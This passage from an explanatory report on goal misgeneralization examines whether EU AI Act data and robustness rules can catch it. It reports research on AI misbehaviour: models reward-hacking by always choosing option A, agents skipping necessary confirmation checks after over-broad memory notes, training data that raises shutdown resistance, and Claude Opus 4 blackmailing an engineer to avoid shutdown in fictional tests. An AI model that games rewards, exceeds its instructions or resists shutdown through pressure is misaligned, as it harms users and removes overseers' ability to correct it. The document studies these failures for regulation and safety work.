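The language-model experiment that best fits the definition resembles a multiple-choice version of CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small open models on school mathematics problems with four options, where the right answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the right answers shuffled among the options.

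The reward was correct for every training problem, but a model could earn it just as well by choosing A as by solving the problem. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A on about 99 percent of the test problems and got about 26 percent right, barely better than guessing. The same model got about 67 percent right when trained with the answer order shuffled. An assessor who saw only the 26 percent would conclude that the model could not do the mathematics.

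In many cases the model could still work out the right answer. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Mishra and colleagues looked for cases where the reasoning reached the right number but the model picked the wrong option. For the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B, a second language model acting as judge found this mismatch in 66 percent of the test problems, compared with 6 percent after training on shuffled answers. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, found it in 19 percent. The two figures are too far apart for either to be treated as a precise measure of retained skill, but both are evidence that the model kept some of it.

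The habit also spread to a prompt where the models chose between honest work and something harmful. The most affected model took the harmful option in 84 percent of 50 samples when it was labeled A, and never when it was labeled B. Although this is only one prompt, it shows how an apparently trivial wrong goal can lead to a harmful choice without any preference for harm. The effect varied across models, and the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. Under Article 15, the affected models would have a clear robustness failure.

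In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with "Alice" and "Bob", training on one label led a model to refuse questions under the other. They also tried a variant in which the unhelpful character, instead of refusing, gives the letter after the correct one, so that A becomes B and D becomes A. Training on one label again made performance worse on the other. This variant is better evidence of retained skill than the refusals, because a model must be able to find the right letter to reliably pick the one after it. The researchers planted the behaviour in both versions.

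Emergent misalignment is much better known and fits the definition less well. It occurs when a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task develops misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as "unintended misgeneralization", which is fair up to a point, since in both a model extends what it learned in a way nobody wanted.

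Emergent misalignment is hard to classify as goal misgeneralization because the label requires that the feedback was correct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by reinforcement learning in which an automatic grader rewarded inaccurate answers. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. If the designers wanted a sound assistant, the training rewarded the wrong thing and the case is closer to a bad specification. The label fits if they wanted only insecure code, because then the feedback was correct and the malicious behavior on other tasks was unintended. But the practical worry is mostly about bad data that gets into training by mistake, and there the feedback is wrong.

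Emergent misalignment largely meets the capability condition. Wang and colleagues found that a couple of hundred harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, so it had evidently not lost the ability to answer decently. It is harder to say which goal the model pursues. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models, fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, for eight behaviours including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles, so a single rate, like a single robustness score, can hide important differences. They also warn that the usual tests can mistake a general loss of ability for misalignment. An assessor might make the reverse mistake with the mathematics models.

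Some later variants avoid the problem of bad feedback because their training data are harmless. In one, a model trained on outdated bird names behaves as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for more cases and collected 6,575 datasets. Many of these look like ordinary training data but make some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, more frequent. When 21 machine-learning researchers predicted the side effects of a sample, they were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 86 percent for a leading language model. This matters for the duty to anticipate foreseeable risks under Article 9, because a provider who reads the data carefully may still foresee little, and could do better by asking a model.

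Most of these datasets are not cases of goal misgeneralization. Another of the behaviours is apologising in distress, and a model that does this somewhat more often is not competently pursuing any goal. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

Ye and colleagues also cite a case from a commercial product. Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 had increased dishonesty after deployment, and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. This may be the section's most important example for a regulator, and it is one of the hardest to classify. The definition of goal misgeneralization could apply if the data rewarded honest negotiation and the model learned to win by any means, but not if the data rewarded a few lies. The provider would have failed an honesty requirement in either case, so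 the example fits the validity category whichever explanation is true.

AI agents that keep notes between sessions are a looser case. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation, and the agents wrote this down. In later sessions, on simulated tasks with much higher stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66 to 81 percent of episodes, depending on the type of task, compared with less than 1 percent without the notes. In another version, the user said only "you should prioritize speed here". Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the priority to that task.

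The agents could make the checks, and they pursued a broader goal than the user had given them. But no training took place, so on a strict reading the definition doesn't apply. That reading would also exclude Gopher, which learned from ten examples in a prompt without any change to its network. If Gopher counts, an agent that learns from its own notes probably should too.

This loose case fits the feedback-loop clause better than Tree Gridworld does. The note is an output of the system, it is biased in the sense of being broader than the instruction, and it becomes an input to later work. Liang and colleagues rated 93 percent of the notes about confirmation as broader than what the user had said. A provider could still argue that keeping notes isn't "learning" under the Act, because the model itself doesn't change.

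### Are the clear cases all video games?

Some researchers hold that experiments have shown goal misgeneralization only in video games, and that these results matter for what they suggest about future systems, since no one is worried about harm from the games themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is consistent with this view, since it still uses the coin game to explain the failure, four years after Langosco and colleagues published the example.

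Gopher is the obvious counterexample, though a weak one. It meets the conditions because the examples in the prompt were correct, the model could do the arithmetic, and it consistently asked a question first. But "ask at least one question" barely counts as a goal. Every example in the prompt had the computer open with a question, so copying the format would explain Gopher's behavior equally well. Someone who wants a clear case to include an agent navigating an environment has some reason to leave Gopher out.

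The mathematics models are harder to dismiss, because training changed them and the reward that caused the problem was correct. Shah and colleagues also reinterpret several image classifiers from earlier work as cases of goal misgeneralization. One was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. Another, trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report it in images from hospitals with sicker patients, so it had partly learned to recognise the hospital. Medical software of this kind can be high-risk under the AI Act, so these cases are closer to what the regulations cover than any of the games. An assessor who tested the X-ray system at another hospital would record a robustness failure.

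The claim that goal misgeneralization occurs "only in video games" is too strong under the DeepMind group's broad definition. A weaker claim is more defensible, since researchers deliberately arranged most of the clear cases, including the mathematics models, and the agent among the spheres, which nobody arranged, was in a simulated world. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found no example in a deployed system and no real-world harm. The business-skills data may since have supplied an example in a deployed system, but the published account is too brief to tell. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples designed to show the failure are little evidence of how often it occurs.

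### Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

Hadshar raises a more basic objection, that it is often hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability. The lesion classifier could be described as competently pursuing the goal of detecting rulers or, as a hospital would see it, as bad at detecting tumours. Langosco and colleagues concede that the distinction is difficult for systems that learn from labelled examples. Hadshar adds that researchers can observe only what a system does, so they cannot know which goal it has learned, if any. And if a badly wrong goal usually makes a system incompetent at its job, developers are unlikely to release such a system.

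The last point is too optimistic, because developers will notice the incompetence only if their tests contain disambiguating cases. A classifier that relies on rulers does well on photographs from any clinic where doctors place a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, and those are the photographs its developers are likely to have.

The usual reply to the rest is that the definitions require only behaviour consistent with a goal, not knowledge of an inner goal. Langosco and colleagues say that for their purposes they need only show that a plausible proxy exists. Hadshar reports a version of this reply, in which a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it.

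This reply is too permissive on its own, because any behaviour is consistent with some goal. An agent stuck in a corner, for example, could be described as competently pursuing the goal of staying there. Shah and colleagues guard against this by choosing examples in which the system achieves a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. Detecting rulers meets that standard, unlike staying in a corner, but deciding which tasks are non-trivial remains a matter of judgement.

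Several goals can also fit the same behaviour, as Shah and colleagues show with a toy example simple enough to work out on paper. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It gives each flight a score by multiplying the price, the number of stops and whether it flies at night by three weights, and adding up the results. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. On one of her past choices, the scores come out like this:

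| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, at night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, at night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, by day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the non-stop flight Alice booked. Her dislike of stops explains the choice so well that the data hardly constrain the other two weights. If the assistant were offered a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, it would book the expensive one. Many other weights, such as 0.999, −5 and 2, would lead to the same booking, but the small differences between them don't matter to Alice.

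This example is also an exception to the claim that nobody can see which goal a system has learned, because the assistant's goal is a list of three numbers. Anyone who read them would know in advance that it would book night flights. A neural network has no such list, so an assessor has to use the tuning test, which checks whether a little extra training brings out the right behaviour.

Mishra and colleagues in effect ran this test when they gave their A-choosing models 200 more training steps with shuffled answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of problems with correct reasoning and a wrong choice fell from 66 percent to under 1 percent, which is strong evidence that the model could still do the mathematics. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share fell only from 43 to 25 percent. Either a persistent habit or a missing skill can cause slow recovery, but this model's written reasoning often contained the right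 number all along, which suggests a habit. The lesion classifier wrote no reasoning, so if it recovered slowly on photographs without rulers, an assessor would not know which failure it had.

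## Can representative training data prevent a wrong goal from being learned?

Representative training data can prevent a system from learning a wrong goal if the situations that would expose that goal are common where people will use the system. If those situations are rare, representative data contain few of them, and if they have never happened, the data contain none. Article 10 of the EU AI Act mainly requires data that match the intended setting. The experiments that corrected a wrong goal used data with enough cases in which the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior. These are different requirements, although one data set can meet both.

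### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 applies to the data that providers use to train a high-risk system, to compare versions during development (validation data) and to test the result. Paragraph 3 requires these data sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Paragraph 4 requires them to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use.

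Under paragraph 2, providers must formulate their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the Act and work out how to address them.

The 2026 amendments did not change any of these three paragraphs. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 10*, marks only paragraphs 1 and 6 as amended and paragraph 5 as deleted. Paragraph 5 had allowed providers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to more organisations, including those that use high-risk systems. The permission could help when a wrong goal is based on a sensitive trait. A provider who suspects that a system follows ethnic origin instead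 of need has to have records of ethnic origin to look for cases where the two would lead to different decisions.

Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, the law presumes that a system meets Article 10(4) if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting of its intended use. The ambulance-dispatch system that learned to prefer central calls would probably qualify if its call records came from the city it serves. The provider would still have to satisfy the rest of Article 10 and all of Article 15.

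A European standard on data quality is in preparation. *Artificial Intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, describes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Completeness may be the most useful of these for finding a wrong goal, because a completeness metric could check whether the data include at least one example of each important combination of features. A representativeness metric would presumably compare proportions in the data with those in the world, and a data set can match those perfectly while lacking the cases that matter.

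Article 10 would still have prevented some of the published failures. If a provider trained the CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and then sold it for levels where the coin could be anywhere, the training data would not represent the intended use. The same is true of Monster Gridworld, where training episodes lasted 25 steps and test episodes lasted 200. Anyone who checked the training data against paragraph 4 should have noticed the difference.

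### How much variety the experiments needed

In Monster Gridworld, longer training episodes provided enough variety to prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal, so nobody had to design special cases. For *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues also trained an agent on episodes of 100 steps, which gave it experience of a world without monsters. It behaved almost identically to an agent trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

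Langosco and colleagues tested the remedy in CoinRun by training agents with the coin randomly placed in different shares of the training levels. When the share was just 2 percent, the agents ran past the coin much less often in the test levels, and larger shares helped further.

The maze with the cheese required more varied training data. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, from size 1 to 16, the mouse did better in fully random mazes, but it relied on location until the region was quite large.

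This result is a problem for measuring a data set by counting its disambiguating cases. Once the region is larger than a single square, the cheese is often somewhere other than the corner, so many of the training mazes separate the two goals. But they separate them only slightly, because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway and probably needs only a short detour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues include the size of the loss in their definition of a disambiguating level. A level is "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls short of the best possible reward by more than C. A data set could therefore contain thousands of disambiguating cases and still do little to train the system away from the proxy, if the loss in each case is tiny.

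They also measured how many such levels are needed in ordinary training, here domain randomization, in which a program keeps drawing new levels at random from a fixed mix. They built three small maze games and mixed two kinds of level, those where the proxy and the goal coincide and those where they mostly don't. The share of the second kind ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with none and all as baselines.

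| Task | Proxy | Share of disambiguating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | The right-hand end of the level | 2% was enough for a large improvement, and they tried no smaller share above zero |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish, where the cheese usually is | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | The top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

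With smaller shares, the agents still did well in the usual levels and scored highly on the proxy in the others, so they had kept their skills. The share needed differs by a factor of ten between two games in which a mouse looks for cheese. A standards committee would therefore have trouble justifying any particular minimum percentage in a data-quality standard.

### Faithful samples with too few useful cases

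A representative sample has roughly the same proportions as the world it came from. If disambiguating cases are rare in the world, they are equally rare in the sample. Suppose that in some city the most urgent emergency call comes from the centre in all but one of every 10,000 dispatch decisions. A faithful set of 100,000 decisions then contains about

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

disambiguating cases. A system that always prefers central calls would be right in 99.99 percent of the decisions. If the provider sets aside 10,000 decisions at random for testing, it can expect one disambiguating case among them, and the chance of getting none at all is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent.

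Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change the proportion of disambiguating cases. A million decisions would include about 100 of them, but that is still 0.01 percent of the total, a hundredth of the lowest share in the table. The maze experiments suggest that the share matters much more than the count. The program kept generating new levels, so agents that trained longer encountered more of the rare ones. Yet when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for much longer on the dish task, the agents became only slightly more robust.

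The provider in the example would need about 1,000 disambiguating cases to reach even 1 percent, while a representative set has ten. Giving those ten cases a hundred times their normal weight would produce the same nominal share, but ten calls would then dominate the result.

If urgency and location have always coincided, a representative sample of any size contains no cases that distinguish them. The proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then applies. It shows that if the same behaviour is best for two goals in every training condition, a training method that guarantees only that the agent is capable may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside those conditions.

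The proof gives no probability for this outcome. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any capable agent over another, whereas the inductive bias of a real method might favour the intended goal. But a provider who relies on that bias is relying on something outside Article 10, which concerns only the data.

An example from the same paper shows why adding the missing cases can be hard. An AI system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. In training, the engineer is always right, so "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" lead to the same answers. The two goals lead to different answers when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The training data would need to include such code to distinguish the goals, but the engineer can't label it correctly.

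Adding them anyway, with the engineer's labels, makes matters worse. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator. The wrong goal, previously one possible outcome, becomes certain. The failure would also be classed as bad specification instead of goal misgeneralization, because the feedback is no longer correct. Article 10 does require data to be as free of errors as possible, but the provider has no way of noticing this error.

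### Does Article 10 allow or require the extra cases?

Adding 1,000 unusual calls to a data set makes it less faithful to the city's ordinary pattern of calls, but Article 10 almost certainly allows this. It requires data to be "sufficiently" representative and to have "appropriate" statistical properties, and neither word means the proportions must be identical. Providers can also meet these standards with a combination of data sets, so they could keep one that reflects the ordinary pattern and add another made up of rare cases.

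Article 10 can reasonably be read to go further and require the extra cases. Data must be as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose. If that purpose is to send crews to the most urgent call wherever it comes from, records in which the most urgent call is nearly always central are incomplete. The duty to address data gaps supports this reading, since a gap that leads to inaccurate dispatching could prevent compliance with Article 15. The duty to examine data for biases that could affect people's health also supports it.

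The argument is strongest once somebody has noticed the gap. Providers have to formulate assumptions about their data. A careful provider might write that the records represent urgent calls from the whole city, and checking that assumption would probably reveal the problem. But Article 10 doesn't specifically require providers to look for features that always occur together, and a provider who checks the share of calls from each district could find those shares accurate. The gap would show up in how often a suburban call was the most urgent one while central calls were waiting, and few people would think to check that unless they already suspected what the system might learn.

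### Training methods that look for the missing cases

Some training methods automatically search for cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied one such method, minimax regret, which doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance.

Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it could have got. For a policy π in a level θ, with V standing for the expected reward,

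G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Ordinary training tries to maximise average reward over the training levels. Minimax regret instead tries to make the largest regret in any level as small as possible. It works as a contest between the agent and an "adversary", a program that picks levels in which the agent's regret is high. The agent trains on those levels, the adversary picks new ones, and so on.

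In the one-in-10,000 case, suppose each level is worth a reward of 1, and an agent that pursues the proxy earns the full reward in the usual levels and nothing in the disambiguating ones. Its average reward is 0.9999, which looks nearly perfect, but its largest regret is 1, the worst possible. An adversary that finds a disambiguating level will keep setting similar ones until the agent stops failing them.

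The adversary has to select mazes for high regret, not just low scores. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every agent scores zero in them. An adversary that selected for low scores could choose only these mazes, and the agent would learn nothing. Their regret is zero because even the best policy fails in them, so selecting for high regret excludes them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralization if training works well enough. In the simplest version, the agent can see everything about the level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within a small ε of that, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and so its average regret is at most ε in any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use. It doesn't matter how rare the disambiguating levels were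 in the original training mix, as long as the adversary can choose them.

Real adversaries are less thorough. The simpler of the two tested stores levels, regularly samples new ones from the ordinary mix, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. It can repeat a rare level many times but can't use one it has never sampled. The more advanced adversary also makes small random changes to stored levels, which lets it explore levels similar to those the agent did poorly on.

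Both need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. One method takes the highest reward the agent has achieved there, which works for any task. The other calculates the true maximum with an algorithm that solves the maze, which is practical only because the mazes are small.

In the corner task, ordinary training needed about 10 percent disambiguating levels to succeed. Every version of minimax regret succeeded with 1 percent, and some with less. The advanced adversary with exact maximum rewards did best, and was robust in all three games at every share of disambiguating levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. That is one-tenth the share of disambiguating calls in the dispatch calculation.

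The usable version of the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The disambiguating levels in that game had many keys and few chests, so an agent was unlikely to achieve a high reward in them by luck. The highest reward achieved so far was therefore well below the true maximum, which made the estimated regret too small, and the adversary chose other levels. A provider who applied minimax regret to a complicated task could underestimate regret in the same way without knowing it, because nobody can calculate the true maximum outside a toy problem.

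When the original mix had no disambiguating levels, the advanced adversary succeeded only if its random changes could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately excluded such changes from their main experiments. When they allowed them, for example by letting the adversary move the cheese out of the corner, the method worked even with no disambiguating levels to start from. Someone therefore still has to decide what the adversary may change, because if it can't move the cheese, it can't create levels that reveal the mouse is running to the corner.

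The method also needs a way to train the system on the cases it finds, and a correct reward for those cases. An ambulance service could probably simulate urgent calls from any district, and its doctors could say which call should come first. The method seems much harder to apply to a system that learns from old chest X-rays, since the provider can't produce new patients on demand and someone would have to establish the right diagnosis. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. They also hope the method will improve with AI capabilities, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing situations in which an agent fails. That is plausible, but their experiments with small maze agents do not test it.

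### Training a language model on cases like the test

Language models have no simple list of levels to search, so developers usually have to write the missing cases themselves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), and their results give reason to worry about plans to collect disambiguating cases and check them off.

Kutasov and colleagues started with fictional tests in which a model acts as an agent and can advance its goal by doing something unethical. In one test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96 percent of runs. They concluded that the main cause of such behavior was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations with a user, while the tests put the model in charge of tools such as email. This is a good argument for representative data, since the training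 no longer resembled how people were using the models.

This is only loosely a case of goal misgeneralization. Kutasov and colleagues think that where the safety training gave no guidance, the models fell back on habits from their earliest training on large amounts of text, including stories about badly behaved AI. That is different from learning a proxy for the rewarded goal. But as in goal misgeneralization, the models were competent and pursued something their designers didn't want, and the obvious remedy was to add the missing situations to the training data.

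Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always declined to act unethically. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its values and reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

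Despite this apparent success, these models did no better on separate automated audits that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

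A data set that looked much less like the tests worked better. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the user, not the AI, is tempted to break the rules. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material produced as much improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

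Training on relevant cases helped on the tests, but showing why one action was better than another mattered more than matching the situation. In CoinRun, few wrong goals still fit the training data once the agent has collected the coin in enough different places. But "don't blackmail the engineer" is compatible with many broader goals, including "behave well in situations that look like this test", and thousands more examples of the same kind don't distinguish between them.

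Another Anthropic project gives more direct evidence that alignment data can fail to determine a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how a developer wants its model to behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training then adopted different values, depending on the earlier documents. A regulator who inspected only the alignment data would have found no difference between the two models.

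Broad variety also helped a little, even when it wasn't aimed at a particular failure. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, describes adding tool definitions and varied instructions to conversations about harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the task, and the users' messages stayed the same, but the models still improved faster on the tests, by a small but significant amount. A provider who doesn't know what to vary may therefore still benefit from changing many things at random, because this could separate the intended goal from a proxy that nobody had thought of.

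### Could better data make a wrong goal more harmful?

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warned that measures which help a system generalise can make things worse if they improve its abilities without changing its goal. Article 10 could have this effect. A provider might respond by collecting calls in more languages, from worse phone lines and in heavier traffic. This would make a dispatch system more skilful without stopping it from prioritising central calls.

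Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat the warning in their paper's broader impact statement, as a reason to work on goals separately from capabilities. Little experimental evidence supports the warning. The closest case is probably Tree Gridworld, where the agent cleared the forest only after it had become good at chopping, but it gained that skill from more practice, not more varied data.

The warning is a good reason to be suspicious of variety in general, as a number to report or a requirement to meet, but a weak reason to avoid varied data. A dispatch system that does its job badly also causes deaths, so a provider can't protect suburban callers by leaving it incompetent. Variety that separates the proxy from the goal has the best experimental record of any remedy so far. Minimax regret is not really an alternative to it, because it works by giving the agent more cases that separate the two.

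The practical difficulty is choosing the right variety to add. If the provider in the dispatch calculation adds 1,000 randomly sampled call records, it can expect to gain 0.1 disambiguating cases. If it instead simulates 1,000 decisions in which the most urgent call is suburban and central calls are waiting, all 1,000 are disambiguating.

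## Can stress tests reveal a wrong goal before deployment?

Stress tests can reveal a wrong goal before deployment if they include situations where that goal and the intended one lead to different choices. In a stress test, testers change a system's conditions to see whether it still performs well. The changes usually make the task harder, which exposes missing skills. But a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can handle the harder task and pass.

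### What an ordinary stress test measures

ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks from two international standards bodies, describes the usual procedure. Testers describe the conditions in which people will use the system and list the changes, or "perturbations", that it should withstand, such as electrical noise in a heart recording, different weather in a photograph or an unfamiliar accent. They set a threshold in advance for how far performance may fall. Then they measure performance with and without each change, and again with "meaningful combinations" of changes. If performance falls by less than the threshold, the system counts as robust to that change.

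This procedure is good at finding missing skills because noise, bad weather and unfamiliar accents hide information that the system needs. System A, the ambulance-dispatch system that misjudges unusual calls on bad lines, would probably do worse once testers added static to recorded calls. System B, which learned to serve the most urgent central call first, might do as well as before, since static doesn't change where a caller is.

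Testers can also try data from new places or groups. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80 percent of the speakers are men. A test like this could catch System B, whose accuracy depends on how often the most urgent call comes from the suburbs. But testers would have to think to vary that frequency, and the draft doesn't require them to look for features a system might follow instead of its intended goal.

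The draft's stability tests could favour a wrong goal, because a system passes if its output stays the same when testers change the input. The CoinRun agent keeps running to the right when somebody moves the coin, so its output is stable. ISO/IEC allow testers to specify that the output should change, and anyone testing CoinRun would presumably do so. But in a less familiar task, it may not be obvious which changes the system should respond to.

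The draft's "reachability" tests are more promising. Testers check whether an agent that acts over many steps can end up in a specified set of states. For CoinRun, they could specify "at the end of the level, with the coin uncollected", and the agent would reach that state repeatedly once the coin was moved. ISO/IEC recommend the statistical version of this test only when the range of possible outputs is small, because testers can otherwise miss sequences of actions that lead to the specified states.

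### Building a test that separates goals

To test for a wrong goal, the tester states the intended goal, lists proxies the system could have learned instead, and creates situations where the goal and the proxies conflict. The tester then records both what the system chose and whether the choice was right.

Suppose a dispatch system has learned one of four rules: to prefer calls that are urgent (as intended), central, close to the crew, or long-waiting. Two tests, each with two calls, are enough to identify which. In the distance test, call X is more urgent and more central, while call Y is closer and has waited longer. In the location test, X is more urgent and closer, while Y is more central and has waited longer.

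| Rule the system follows | Choice in the distance test | Choice in the location test | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent | X | X | 2 |
| Central | X | Y | 1 |
| Closest | Y | X | 1 |
| Longest waiting | Y | Y | 0 |

A system that prefers central calls and one that prefers close calls get the same score, because each makes one correct choice, but testers can tell them apart by looking at which calls each chose. In principle, n tests of this kind can separate up to 2ⁿ rules, because there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of choices. Real systems make ordinary mistakes and may weigh several features together, so testers would need many pairs of calls of each type.

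Testers should check separately whether the system can judge urgency. They could give it two calls from the same street that arrived at the same time and differ only in urgency. If it ranks those correctly but fails the location test, it can judge urgency but is pursuing a different goal.

A single test that sets the proxy against the intended goal may also fail to expose the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call some levels only "possibly" distinguishing, because a system can sometimes pursue the proxy perfectly and still achieve the intended goal. Suppose a mouse that always runs to the corner has two equally short routes there, and the cheese is on one of them. The mouse may get the cheese by luck, and the tester would record a success.

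Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for high-regret situations during training. The same search could probably also test a finished system, without anyone having to list the proxies. It would have the same limits as in training, because testers must be able to score the intended goal in those situations and decide what the search may vary. They would then have to examine the system's choices to see whether it had lacked a skill or pursued the wrong goal.

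### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

Before goal misgeneralization was named, researchers knew that models with similar scores on ordinary tests could still differ greatly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in vision, language and medical systems. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing.

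D'Amour and colleagues first explain the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But when nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the share of people infected at the peak is

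1 − (1 + ln R)/R, with R = βD,

which is about 23 percent in one case and 40 percent in the other. A forecaster could fit the early data perfectly and still be badly wrong about the peak.

Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones.

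Pixelation mainly tests skill, but another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues came closer to distinguishing between goals. It used 15 versions of a hospital model that predicts acute kidney injury. Patients who need close monitoring often have extra blood tests at unusual hours, so a model can use the timing and number of tests as proxies for illness. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis from the data. The models did worse, and some lost much more accuracy than others. After these changes, two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions at mostly different points in the patients' records.

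D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All had an accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The most accurate models did not consistently rely more on gender, so accuracy did not require the stereotype.

For compliance, these results mean that a stress test provides evidence about one trained model, so a provider who retrains a system should test it again, even with the same data and code. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model would pass others. In the language experiments, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated.

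D'Amour and colleagues detected underspecification through differences between copies, but this method won't find every wrong goal. If training reliably produces the same proxy, as it did in CoinRun, the copies won't differ.

Later research has mostly strengthened the argument for specific tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of a prostate cancer model, lists stress tests in medical imaging, clinical prediction and language. It also describes a method that compares explanations of models from the same training process, which could help when two models give similar answers for different reasons. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) reports that a difference of about 1 percent between two methods is highly likely to lead to a false claim that one is better. A larger test set did not solve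 this problem in its calculations.

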